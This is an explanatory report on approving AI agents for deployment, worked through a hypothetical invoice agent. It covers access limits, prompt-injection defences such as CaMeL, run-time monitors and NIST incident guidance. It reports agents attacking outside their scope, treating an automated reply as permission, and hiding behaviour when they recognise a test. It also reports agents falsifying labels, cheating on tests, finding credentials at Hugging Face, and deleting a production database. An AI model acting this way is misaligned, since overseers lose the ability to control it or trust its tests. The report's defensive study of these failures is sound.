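OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, alone gave reason to expect that Astra would stay within its authorised scope better than Sol. In AISI's simulation, however, Astra completed out-of-scope attacks more than four times as often as Sol, while the older GPT-5.5 completed none.

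AISI modelled its simulation on recent cases in which agents had tried to plant malicious code in real public software. In the scenario, earlier attempts at the exercise had failed, and someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models simulated the tools and websites, so the agents could not affect anything real. AISI had again switched off the cyber classifiers, so the 29.2% does not apply to Astra as customers receive it and is closer to an estimate of what might happen if those classifiers failed.

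OpenAI's decoy test and AISI's simulation can both be accurate, because the agents faced different temptations in each. OpenAI cautions that its test provides limited evidence about other tasks, because it covered only two planted services during unusually hard exercises. OpenAI expanded its discussion of such limits six days after publishing the card.

The wording of the instructions also made a large difference. OpenAI's card reports that AISI found 60 out-of-scope attacks in 499 samples (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and 2 in 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% and the 29.2% presumably come from different sets of runs or different ways of counting, so neither is a dependable estimate of how often Astra would make such attacks elsewhere. An official could require the stricter wording as a condition of approval, but would still have to decide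 whether two attacks in 500 samples were acceptable.

Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The wholesale firm relies on a similar safeguard when its agent puts questions in the clerk's queue. If the queue sent an automatic "thank you, please carry on" while the clerk was on holiday, the agent might take that as an answer.

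AISI's tests revealed this conduct before Astra's public release, but AISI knew what to look for because similar incidents had already happened. It says that finding failures which earlier models never showed "remains an urgent and open technical question". An official would have found AISI's results in the full system card, but not in the seven points of the shorter overview.

OpenAI also tried to make a test resemble ordinary work. It took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. It removed the last turn of each conversation and had Astra and Sol each write a new one, with a language model imitating the tools. An automated monitor flagged serious misconduct, such as deleting data without asking, in 34 of Astra's tasks (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%).

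A claim about failure rates requires a representative sample of tasks, and this comes closer to one than the decoy test does. However, it represents work inside OpenAI, and the company says the results are less useful as a direct measure of safety elsewhere. Astra received fewer flags in total but more for searching for credentials, which might matter most to an official whose agent works on systems that hold passwords.

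### When a model recognises a test

A test is a poor guide to later conduct if the agent behaves differently because it knows it is being tested. In OpenAI's simulation of Codex, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The rate in the original conversations, which came from several models, was 0.76%. The simulation was still fairly realistic. A judge model asked to pick the genuine version from a pair chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

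Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, found much higher rates of test awareness in its own exercises. Astra expressed awareness of a test in 41.1% of samples at one high setting for reasoning effort and in 50.6% at the maximum. In one exercise, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas Sol did so in 36 of 100. Because Apollo had only three days for testing and Astra often expressed awareness of the tests, Apollo does not consider the low rates of misconduct substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment (how closely its conduct matches what its developers intend).

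A simple calculation shows how much recognition might hide. Suppose an agent never misbehaves when it recognises a test, misbehaves at a rate $r$ when it doesn't, and recognises a share $a$ of tests. The tester will observe a rate of

$$(1-a) \times r$$

If $a$ is 50.6% and the observed rate is 0.17%, then $r$ is about 0.34%. Recognizing tests would have hidden about half of Astra's misconduct, but the corrected rate would still be about a hundredth of Sol's 36%. In a similar check of its Codex results, OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test, and Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misconduct than Sol.

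Both calculations count only the suspicions that a model writes down. They would understate the problem if Astra often recognised a test without saying so, or if it mainly recognised the tests where it would otherwise have misbehaved. OpenAI reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it, so a low rate of stated suspicion is less reassuring for Astra than it would be for Sol.

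If a model reasons during an evaluation about how it will be graded, OpenAI says testers can treat that evaluation much like one whose questions the model saw in training. An official would then give a good result less weight, without concluding that the agent is dangerous.

Recognizing a test can also make an agent look worse than it is, because it may take less care if it thinks nothing around it is real. In AISI's simulation, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated and sometimes spotted inaccuracies. If it attacked only when it had worked out that the targets were fake, AISI's results would be much weaker evidence about its real-world conduct.

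But an agent may be wrong about what is real. In earlier incidents, according to AISI's account in the system card, models from other developers incorrectly stated that parts of their environment were simulated, then acted out of scope. AISI has also been unable to establish when the agents in its July test understood that they were dealing with real people. In September 2026, it was still running experiments to find out how much Astra's suspicions had affected its actions.

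## Limiting what an agent can reach

An agent that recognises a test may behave well during it and badly afterwards, but it cannot use a payment tool it doesn't have. Under the first proposed replacement for deployment-time characterisation, the official therefore certifies the limits around the agent and does not try to describe what it will choose to do. The Five Eyes agencies and the Frontier Model Forum both recommend such limits.

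### What the official certifies

These limits are deterministic controls, meaning that ordinary software outside the model enforces them and gives the same verdict on the same request every time. If deterministic controls block every path to a harm, the agent cannot cause that harm, whatever the model decides. This requires controls that refuse the action outright. The wholesale firm's hold on entries above €10,000 is deterministic, but it leaves the decision to the clerk, so the agent can still enter a false invoice for €12,000 if the clerk confirms it.

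An official who relies on this claim doesn't need the agent's error rate. The official does need to know which harms to exclude, which paths lead to them and whether the controls work. For a harm $H$,

$$P(H) \le P(\text{someone missed a path to } H) + P(\text{a control fails})$$

Neither term includes how the model reads an e-mail, although an agent that looks for weaknesses can make a control fail more often.

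Suppose the finance director wants to rule out payments to bank accounts that no employee has checked. The agent has no payment tool and cannot edit the supplier file. But the tool for entering invoices might have an optional bank account field, and the accounting system might use a number entered there instead of the one on file. If the agent copied a forger's account number into the field, the clerk's next weekly payment run would send the money to the forger. A technician can find this path by reading the tool's documentation and close it by removing the field.

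Large organisations will find it harder to list the paths. Apostolu writes in *Agentic AI Raises the Stakes for Federal Identity Governance* that US agencies may already lack a complete view of who or what can reach sensitive information. He works for Okta, which sells identity software and so has an interest in the claim, but an agency without that view could not honestly certify that it had found every path.

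The controls also have to be placed where the agent can't change or bypass them. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tells customers to put deterministic controls outside the agent's reasoning, because prompt injection can override an instruction telling the agent to refuse. Isolation that looks strong can still fail. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, the break-in at Hugging Face involved about 1,200 agents that were intended to run in isolation. They set up an unauthorised channel to each other and found working Hugging Face credentials.

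An approval based on limits therefore still depends on a description that someone sets in advance, but engineers can inspect an agent's surroundings far more easily than a model's judgement.

### How the limits work

Isolated execution limits what a program can damage on the computer where it runs. When a supplier's attachment arrives, the invoice agent's harness could open it in a container, a closed-off environment that holds only that file and a program to read it. The container has no passwords or network connection, so malware in the attachment would have nothing to steal. Once the container returns the text, the harness deletes the container. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, suggests a tightly controlled container for agents that run commands on a user's own machine.

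Network limits control where an agent can send data. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* proposes a design in which an agent can reach nothing by default. To send anything, the agent needs a revocable permission that specifies the destination, the type of data and the purpose. A small program beside each agent, called a sidecar, intercepts every request and allows it, removes part of it, refuses it or asks the user. The sidecars get their rules from a central system that the agents cannot contact or alter.

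The invoice agent needs to connect only to the mail server, the accounting system and the AI company that runs its model. An agent that browses the web is harder to confine, because a request to read a page can also carry data out. The agent can put a price or a password into the address it requests, and whoever runs the site will receive it. Vinay Thakker, a technology executive, discusses this route and another, installing software packages, in *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (Help Net Security, 2026).

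Permissions that last for one task limit what an agent can do with the access it has. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a hypothetical case in which an employee asks an assistant for permission to view a customer's dashboard. The software takes her identity from her signed-in session, finds the exact dashboard and checks that she is entitled to ask. The agent then shows her the request it will submit. When she confirms, the software records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one allowed action, submitting a single request for viewing access. The receiving system accepts a matching request once. A request for a different dashboard needs a new confirmation, and unused permission expires.

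The employee's confirmation offers no protection if the agent can click the button itself, so a risky request should require something the agent can't produce, such as a fingerprint. In an earlier test, someone told an assistant that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. The assistant skipped the request form and tried to change the permissions directly, although nobody had told it to.

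The wholesale firm could issue a separate permission for each incoming message. Each permission would allow one entry against one purchase order, up to the amount not yet invoiced. Wrong entries could then never exceed the total value of the firm's open orders. If those orders come to €150,000, the finance director would have to consider a worst case of that amount, instead of the €2 million a week that the earlier limits allowed.

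### Who is acting, and for whom

These permissions are of little use if the agent runs under an existing login. In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) imagines a purchasing agent whose developers, in a hurry, give it an old software account with broad rights. Two weeks later, auditors find orders beyond its authority and altered bank details for suppliers. The investigators have only scattered logs to work from, and no named person is responsible for the agent.

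Thakker's rule is that an agent always gets its own identity. If it does a job for the business, as the invoice agent does, its permissions match that job. If it does a task for one person, each request also carries that person's identity, and the agent can do only what both are allowed to do:

$$\text{allowed actions} = \text{agent's permissions} \cap \text{requester's permissions}$$

If a warehouse worker asked an accounts assistant for the payroll, the assistant would have to refuse, even though it can open the payroll for the finance director. When one agent hands part of a task to another, the second should receive no more authority than the first had. NIST mentions a specification called Transaction Tokens that is meant to narrow authority at each handover.

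Identity can also help with agents that change after approval. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes a short-lived identity tied to the signature of the agent's current code and model, which other systems check before every critical operation. Under this scheme, when the technician replaced the invoice agent's model in February, the agent would have lost access until someone approved the new version. The check would not have covered the supplier notes unless the firm had included them in the signature.

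On 27 October 2026, NIST published ten tenets in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a blog post by Harold Booth and three co-authors. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity that an organisation can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved when more is at stake. Its actions should go into a record that it cannot alter and that shows any tampering.

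The most important principle for approval is to keep what an agent is permitted to do separate from what it decides to try. An urgent e-mail might lead the invoice agent's model to request a change to a supplier's bank details. A separate system would check the agent's identity and the requested action against the permissions on file, and would refuse. It would ignore the model's reasons, however convincing. An official can examine and certify that system without predicting what the model will request.

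NIST intends the tenets to work together. One of its concerns is the "confused deputy", a trusted program that somebody tricks into using its authority for them. According to Biometric Update, NIST thinks preventing this requires combining traceable delegation, least privilege, separation of policy from the agent's decisions, and deterministic access decisions. Organisations would apply the tenets according to the risk of what the agent does.

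NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet. So for now the tenets are a design target, and an official can't expect a supplier to satisfy all ten. NIST plans to run demonstrations and then publish a practice guide with working examples. The NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, is still asking for comments through its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

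Setting least privilege for an agent may remain difficult even after the missing standards are written. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* how to do this when nobody can fully predict the actions an agent will need. A tenet that calls for minimal access doesn't answer the question, because someone still has to work out what the minimum is.

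### Keeping commands apart from data

Permissions and network rules restrict an agent's requests but leave it open to instructions in whatever it reads. CaMeL, a design from researchers mainly at Google and ETH Zurich, goes further by preventing outside text from choosing the agent's actions. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Applied to the invoice agent, it would work as follows:

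1. One model sees the firm's instructions but never a supplier's e-mail. It writes a short program: read the message, extract the supplier, order number and amount, look up the order, enter the invoice if the amounts agree, and otherwise ask the clerk.
2. A second model reads the e-mail and fills in the three values. It has no tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels every value with its source and with who may receive it.
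4. Before each tool request, the software checks those labels against the firm's policies. One policy might forbid any bank account number that came from an e-mail from entering the accounting system.

A hidden instruction to look up every supplier's prices would not change the program, because the first model wrote the program before any model saw the e-mail. The second model might obey the instruction, but it can only return a strange value for the order number.

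Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, the set of simulated workplaces that CAISI also used. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with what they call provable security, compared with 84% for a system without the defence, or about one-twelfth fewer tasks. An earlier version of their paper reported 67% for CaMeL. "Provable" here means the guarantee follows from the design, provided the policies are right and the software has no flaws that matter.

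The design reduces performance more when an agent has to look at each screen before it knows what to do next. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster and colleagues (2026) adapted the approach to agents that operate a computer by having a model write a plan with all its branches in advance. On a standard set of computer tasks, their system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. They also found that an attacker could alter what appeared on the screen to make the agent take a wrong branch of a valid plan.

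The invoice agent has a similar weakness, because CaMeL protects the choice of steps and the movement of data but does not ensure that the data is true. A forger who knows a genuine order number and its amount can put both on a fake invoice, and the program will enter it as designed.

The original agent could read "your buyer agreed the new price on Tuesday" and decide what to do about a €21 difference, whereas in the CaMeL version the program has to specify in advance what happens when the amounts disagree. The firm could describe the new system much more completely, partly because it would have given up the judgement that made an agent attractive.

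### The invoice agent's permissions

The table shows a strict version of the invoice agent, with the limits described so far but without CaMeL. The last column lists harm the agent could do while staying within those limits.

| Resource | What the agent may do | What it cannot do | What enforces the limit | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices mailbox | Read messages and attachments | Send or delete messages, or open other mailboxes | Mail server | It reads private information that someone sent there |
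| Supplier and order records | Look up suppliers and orders | Change any record | Accounting system | It matches an invoice to the wrong order |
| Invoice entries | Make one entry per message, up to the part of the order not yet invoiced | Enter a bank account or release a payment | Accounting system | It enters a forged invoice that quotes a genuine order |
| Clerk's queue | Post a question | Answer its own question | Queue software | It misleads the clerk or reveals something in the question |
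| Supplier notes | Read and add notes on the supplier in the message | Read notes on other suppliers | Harness | It saves a false note |
| Network | Contact the mail server, the accounting system and the AI company | Contact anyone else | Firewall | It sends the AI company more than the task requires |

Once a technician has inspected the systems and tried some forbidden requests, the finance director could sign a statement such as "the agent cannot release a payment".

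The main objection to relying on such a table is that an agent can do harm through a series of permitted actions. Suppose the clerk forwards an expense claim with a physiotherapist's bill. The agent reads it, as the first row allows, and then, as the fourth row allows, asks in the queue whether the firm pays for this employee's back treatment. If warehouse staff can also see the queue, the agent has disclosed health information to them without breaking any limit.

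An agent can also take only permitted actions and still produce a result its limits were meant to prevent. A supplier with a €24,000 order might send three invoices for €8,000 in separate e-mails, so that none reaches the €10,000 hold. The agent makes one entry per message, stays within the order's value, and enters €24,000 without the clerk's confirmation. A rule that added up each supplier's entries over a week would catch this, but someone would have to anticipate the problem to write that rule.

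Thakker recommends short-lived credentials and a proxy that attaches them to each request so that the agent never holds them, but he says neither stops a hijacked agent from misusing access it legitimately has. A badly designed proxy can make matters worse by adding credentials to any request the agent makes.

*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* proposes a partial solution in which every piece of data would carry a label, and a check at each transfer would compare the sender, recipient, task and labels with a fixed rule. Under the rule "health information goes only to the personnel department", the check would stop the agent's question before it reached the queue. But something has to recognise that a physiotherapist's bill is health information. If a language model attaches the labels, they are not deterministic even though the check is, so the firm again needs evidence of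 how often a model makes mistakes.

The objection therefore reduces what an official can certify, but it does not make the limits pointless. The agent in the table still cannot pay anyone, write to outsiders or open the managing director's mailbox. Those restrictions may prevent the worst things that could happen in an accounts department. They prevent much less when the agent's ordinary permissions are themselves dangerous, as with the Five Eyes agencies' hypothetical patching agent that could delete security logs.

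### What narrow limits cost

The finance director can estimate how much extra work some limits create. Earlier, the agent received about 20 invoices a week with small price differences and referred 30% of them, or six, to the clerk. If all 20 are overcharges, the new cap on entries sends all of them to the queue. At five minutes each, the 14 extra questions take the clerk another 70 minutes a week. The firm might gladly accept the extra work, or it might decide that a €21 overcharge is not worth five minutes and raise the cap by 3%.

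Other limits rule out some uses entirely. The agent cannot send e-mail, so it cannot ask a supplier for a missing order number. A tool for replying to suppliers could save the clerk a good deal of work, but it would also let the agent tell the packaging supplier what a competitor charges, since the agent can look up both companies' orders. Restricting the tool to a template that asks only for an order number would prevent that disclosure, but the agent could not then answer a supplier's questions.

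Setting limits in advance is much harder for an assistant that takes any request from any employee. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* argues that authority should match the task, the resource and the duration. In its example, an agent that summarises documents for a purchasing specialist gets read access to one dataset and nothing else, even if another system would make the work easier. That is sensible when someone knows which dataset holds the answer. But if an employee asks why deliveries to one customer keep arriving late, the agent may have to search orders, e-mails and staff rotas before anyone knows which it needed.

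The usual solution is to let the agent ask for more access as it works. NIST warns that people who receive too many of these requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. Attackers exploit the same habit by flooding employees with login prompts until someone accepts one. An organisation can reduce the number of requests by approving a plan for the whole task, but then somebody has to judge a plan whose steps may depend on what the agent finds.

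Tight limits may also lead an agent to look for ways around them. NIST writes that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may exploit vulnerabilities or find abandoned credentials to gain more access. This concern is not just theoretical, since OpenAI's agents found credentials at Hugging Face, although they were taking part in a hacking evaluation. If a firm restricts its agent's account but leaves an administrator's password in a shared folder, the agent could still use that password to get around the restriction.

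### Treating the model as an untrusted user

Operating system specialists have a reply to several of these objections, because they have spent decades protecting computers from users whose actions nobody could predict. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) applies that experience to agents. It compares the model to an untrusted user and the harness to the kernel, the core of an operating system that determines which requests to carry out. It compares tools to system calls, which programs use to request that the kernel open a file or use the network.

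On this view, an administrator who wants to run a safe computer needs a kernel that checks every request and that the user can't modify, rather than a description of the user's behaviour. The comparison also shows where to look for faults in the harness. If the part that checks file access runs with the same privileges as the part that handles outside text, an attacker who takes over the text handling also controls the access checks.

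Pirch and colleagues looked for such faults in four agents that people install on their own computers and extend with third-party "skills". They chose OpenClaw, the best-known agent of this kind, along with a version designed for security, a minimal version and one that wraps an existing agent in a protected environment. Several of the protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities. All four agents, including those whose developers had made security a priority, mixed trusted and untrusted text in the same model input, whereas an operating system keeps the memory of separate programs apart. All four also checked file access at the same privilege level at which they processed input.

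They conclude that developers could reduce many of these weaknesses with well-established techniques, although some of the things these agents do remain insecure by design. The first point is encouraging for anyone who wants to certify limits, because it suggests that many current failures come from poor engineering. But they also found that running the agents securely takes careful configuration and detailed knowledge that many people who install them at home will not have. They left out coding agents, which usually run in more tightly controlled environments, so their results probably reflect the less secure agents on the market.

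The comparison is less helpful for harm caused by permitted actions. An operating system can stop an accountant from opening a colleague's files, but not from sending a rival a price list that the job requires them to read. Employers have other reasons to trust the accountant. A model, however, may begin following a stranger's instructions halfway through a task, and the harness will still receive its requests under the same identity and permissions.

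## Checking what an agent does while it runs

Even if the wholesale firm restricts the invoice agent's access, it can still lose money when the agent uses its ordinary permissions to enter a forged invoice. The second proposed replacement for deployment-time characterisation deals with such cases by judging the agent while it acts rather than on the day it is approved. Software, another model or a person examines what the agent is doing and decides whether to let it continue. The official approves these checks, so they need to know what the checks examine, how often they are wrong and what happens when they find a problem.

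### Logging, alerting, blocking and stopping

Suppose a forger sends a €6,000 invoice that quotes a genuine order. The agent enters it on Monday morning, and the clerk pays the week's invoices on Thursday.

If the firm only logs the agent's actions and reads the log at the end of the month, the forger will already have the money. The log can still help the firm find the forger's other invoices and refuse the next one, if it still exists. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga writes that Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. Organisations typically keep such logs for 90 days, so logs of the breaches could have been deleted before Google confirmed them.

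An alert on Monday gives the clerk three days to cancel the entry. Alerts work well for harms that take time to develop, as long as somebody is there to read them. According to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), OpenAI says its current monitors, when tested on a replay of the Hugging Face break-in, would have raised the alarm more than 30 hours before agents got into the platform's systems. OpenAI had expanded the monitoring after that incident, so the replay tested a case its designers already knew. Except in its most advanced training, the company's alerts reach staff only in working hours, so a 30-hour warning could run out over a weekend before anyone reads it.

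A block prevents the entry, but the check must finish before the action can go ahead. Comparing two numbers takes no noticeable time, while a second model that reads the whole e-mail might add several seconds to every invoice.

Stopping the agent prevents whatever it would have done next, which matters if one bad action suggests more will follow. But it doesn't undo Monday's entry, and it delays honest suppliers' invoices. Stopping the agent can also be difficult. Participants in a NIST workshop in May pointed out that an agent can act through several connected services, so isolating one computer may not be enough, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The firm would also have to revoke the agent's credentials.

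An organisation that can't tell how far a problem has spread may switch off more than it needs to. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) warns of "excessive system-wide suspension" for this reason, and treats the ability to observe an AI system as a separate criterion from the ability to contain it. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that AI companies tightened containment quickly after the incidents of summer 2026, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the models can do.

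### Rules about sequences

Many run-time checks judge each action separately. Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Agentic AI*, argue that such checks miss harms that arise from several permitted actions together. They give two examples, neither of which involves an attack on the agent. In the first, an agent divides up the capacity of a 5G mobile network, part of which the operator reserves for emergency services. The agent repeatedly lowers that part's priority. Each change passes the check, but the network then fails to recover within the time its rules require. If the check allowed any cut of up to 5%, for instance, ten cuts of that size would leave about 60% of the original capacity, since $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. In the second, a hospital agent brings forward several discharges. Each is justified, but together they break the care pathway's rule on observation time.

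To apply a rule about a sequence, the harness has to remember something about earlier steps. Suppose the wholesale firm gives its agent a tool for e-mailing suppliers and adopts the rule "no outside message after reading bank details". The harness keeps a flag $b$, which starts at 0 for each invoice and changes to 1 once the agent has read any bank details. Before each action $a_t$, the harness applies the rule

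$$\text{block } a_t \text{ if } b_{t-1} = 1 \text{ and } a_t \text{ sends a message outside the firm}$$

The table runs this rule on two sequences.

| Step | First sequence | Flag after step | Verdict | Second sequence | Flag after step | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the invoice | 0 | Allow | Read the invoice | 0 | Allow |
| 2 | E-mail the supplier for the missing order number | 0 | Allow | Read the supplier's bank details | 1 | Allow |
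| 3 | Read the supplier's bank details | 1 | Allow | E-mail the supplier for the missing order number | 1 | Block |
| 4 | Enter the invoice | 1 | Allow | Put a question in the clerk's queue | 1 | Allow |

A check of the e-mail alone would give the same result both times, because the message and the recipient could be identical. The rule is a deterministic control that distinguishes the two cases by the order of the agent's actions.

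The block in the second sequence was probably unnecessary, because the agent was only asking for an order number. The rule applies whatever a message contains, so it blocks some harmless messages along with any that would reveal an account number. The firm could reduce unnecessary blocks by having the agent settle its questions before it opens the bank details. The firm also has to decide when to reset the flag. Resetting it after each invoice is too early if the supplier notes can hold bank details, because the agent would still have them the next day.

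Several groups are working on software for such rules. *Tether* (2026), for example, presents a formally verified policy engine that tracks an agent's earlier actions. Formal verification can show that an engine applies a rule as written, but people still have to write a suitable rule.

Lotfi and colleagues think current methods fall short here. Engineers write the rules by hand, so the rules cover only sequences that someone thought of. Language models can translate regulations and technical standards into formal rules, but they can't guarantee that the result is complete or faithful to the original. Enforcement also tends to cover one agent at a time, but two agents can break a rule together even if each follows it individually. Lotfi and colleagues propose a research agenda but don't test a solution. These problems also limit how far run-time checks can replace a description written in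 advance, because a rule about sequences is itself a short description of what the agent must not do.

*AgentWard* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, April 2026) describes a design meant to catch sequences that nobody has described exactly. It places a layer of checks at each of five stages. The first layer inspects an agent's add-ons and settings when the agent starts, and the others examine incoming material, changes to memory, the agent's plan and the final action. The layers share a record of warnings, so a warning too weak to justify a block can still make later layers stricter. For example, if a supplier's e-mail looked odd, the memory layer could refuse to save a note from it about new bank details, and the action layer could require approval for the entry.

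Zhang and colleagues built a prototype for OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers, and describe two cases. In the first, an add-on's files didn't match its description. The first layer recorded a warning, a later one found that the agent's plan went beyond the user's request, and the last blocked access to a sensitive file. In the second, the memory layer blocked an attempt to plant instructions in the agent's memory through outside text. They chose these cases to show how the layers work together and don't report detection or false-alarm rates. An official would need both, particularly because the layer that reviews plans relies on a language model's judgement.

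### When most alarms are false

False alarms matter so much because harmful actions are usually rare. Suppose an organisation's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The share of its alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 10}{0.95 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 99{,}990} = \frac{9.5}{1{,}009.4} \approx 0.9\%$$

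The organisation gets about 1,010 alarms a day, and fewer than 10 of them are real. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take 84 hours, a full day's work for more than ten people. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 10,500.

When misconduct is common, a much larger share of the same monitor's alarms are real. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated or tried to cheat in 12.6% of AISI's tests of hacking ability. If 12.6% of the 100,000 actions were harmful, about 93% of the alarms would be real. A supplier that tests its monitor on a collection full of attacks can therefore report a much higher share of real alarms than a customer will get in ordinary work.

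Serious incidents appear to be rare, even in testing. One AI company disclosed six in 141,006 evaluations, about four in 100,000, according to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, which summarises an article sponsored by the identity-security company BeyondTrust. Each evaluation can contain many actions, so the rate per action was probably lower.

A detector that reads whole sessions can still produce mostly false alarms. *Beyond the Prompt*, from the data company Snowflake, describes a detector that looks mainly for people using agents to hack, and reports on a trial with the company's internal data. Reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions, confirmed the alert in 21 (3.4%) and found that 561 (92%) were authorised engineering or security work. The other 28 remained unsettled. Much of the legitimate work, such as checking permissions or reviewing defences,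 involved the same steps as an attack. The trial covers one company's own detector, and a review of flagged sessions can't show how much misconduct it missed.

A second monitor can considerably reduce the number of alarms to review. If it had the same error rates as the first but made unrelated mistakes, checking the 1,010 alarms would leave about 19 a day, nine of them real. The pair would miss about one harmful action a day, instead of one every two days. The assumption of unrelated mistakes is generous, since an unusual but legitimate job may well set off both monitors. They should share fewer mistakes if they use different kinds of evidence. Diario TI describes four layers at OpenAI: probes of the model's internal activity, a model that reads the conversation and written reasoning, an agent that investigates, and a comparison with network logs for sensitive work.

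The wholesale firm has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its agent makes about 800 tool requests a week, so a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of them would raise about eight false alarms a week, which the clerk can easily check. But if the agent takes only two harmful actions a year, the clerk will see nearly 220 false alarms for each real one.

Letting the monitor act by itself would spare the clerk, but each false alarm would interrupt the agent. SC Media's *AI in network detection and response* describes an automated system that cuts off part of a company's network at 03:14 because of a model's score. Six hours later, nobody can work out why, because the traffic records have expired. The article argues that some automatic responses need corroborating evidence even when the model's confidence score is 98%. The firm's rule about bank details is better suited to automatic blocking, because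 the log can show which two steps triggered it.

### Asking a person first

The firm could instead have the clerk approve every request. The agent was supposed to save the clerk time, but approving 800 requests a week at 30 seconds each would take nearly seven hours. Coding agents would need more approvals. BeyondTrust counted about 1.28 million commands over four weeks in response to some 132,000 user requests, according to Lebanon24. Someone who approved each command would make about ten decisions per user request.

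These numbers make it easy to believe NIST's warning that people start clicking "allow" without reading. A reviewer who approved all of Snowflake's flagged sessions unread would have been right about 92% of the time, and would have had little reason to read the next one more carefully. The figures support the argument about fatigue only indirectly, because they measure how much people would have to review, not how attentively they do it. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants in NIST's May workshop warned of a separate problem, that agents' failures may unfold faster than people can respond. The harness therefore has to hold a risky action until someone answers, because a message sent while the action goes ahead may come too late.

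Defenders of human approval reply that an organisation can reserve it for irreversible actions. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes a case that supports them. In May 2026, an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses, came across mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a live database and its backups. The chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. Asking a person to confirm might have saved the data, and few people would tire of requests that appear only when an agent is about to delete a database.

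The reply works well for the invoice agent. Staff can correct a wrong entry until the clerk releases the payment, so the clerk already makes the decision that is hard to reverse. If the firm added the e-mail tool and the agent wrote to ten suppliers a week, the clerk would approve ten messages instead of 800 requests. To set this up, a technician has to sort the tools by whether staff can undo their effects, without having to predict the agent's choices. Sorting is harder for an agent that can run any command, since the same command might delete a temporary file or the only copy of the accounts.

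However, requiring approval only for irreversible actions doesn't prevent a series of reversible actions from causing irreversible harm. The operator of the 5G network could reverse any one of the agent's changes, but it couldn't restore emergency calls that had already failed. An approval rule would have to cover the combined effect of the agent's actions as well as each individual action.

### The federal practices of October 2026

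On 16 October 2026, NIST published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, joint guidance with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on agents that exceed their limits. The guidance contains ten voluntary practices and uses "SI" to mean AI. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they say it may also apply to deployers.

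An "SI control incident" is one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. The policies can be implicit, and the incident need not affect anyone outside the operator's organization. A near-miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one.

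"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. If the invoice agent found an administrator's password and used it on its own initiative to open other mailboxes, that would be a control incident. If it did so because of hidden text in a supplier's e-mail, the agencies would treat the action as instructed, and the firm would have an ordinary cybersecurity incident. If the agent just misread an invoice, that would probably be neither kind of incident.

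The practices fall into five phases. The table draws on the original document and on summaries in National Law Review and in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

| Phase | What the agencies recommend | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Limit access, state the task's bounds, test the controls and run drills | Practise revoking the agent's credentials |
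| Detect | Monitor the model, harness, host computer and network, and test the monitors | Log tool requests where the agent can't edit them |
| Respond | Preserve evidence, including refused requests, and shut down the affected activity | Pause the agent and keep a copy of its supplier notes |
| Recover | Rebuild from a verified baseline and confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident | Replay the incident before restarting |
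| Report | Tell affected parties, the government and, where appropriate, the public | Tell any supplier whose data the agent disclosed |

The guidance includes one detection method, the canary, that largely avoids the false-alarm problem. A canary is a decoy that signals when an agent has gone outside its bounds. For example, the wholesale firm could put a fake password in a folder the agent doesn't need for processing invoices. Legitimate work would almost never set it off, so the clerk would have good reason to take each alarm seriously. A canary can't detect a forged invoice, though, because the agent can enter one without leaving its bounds.

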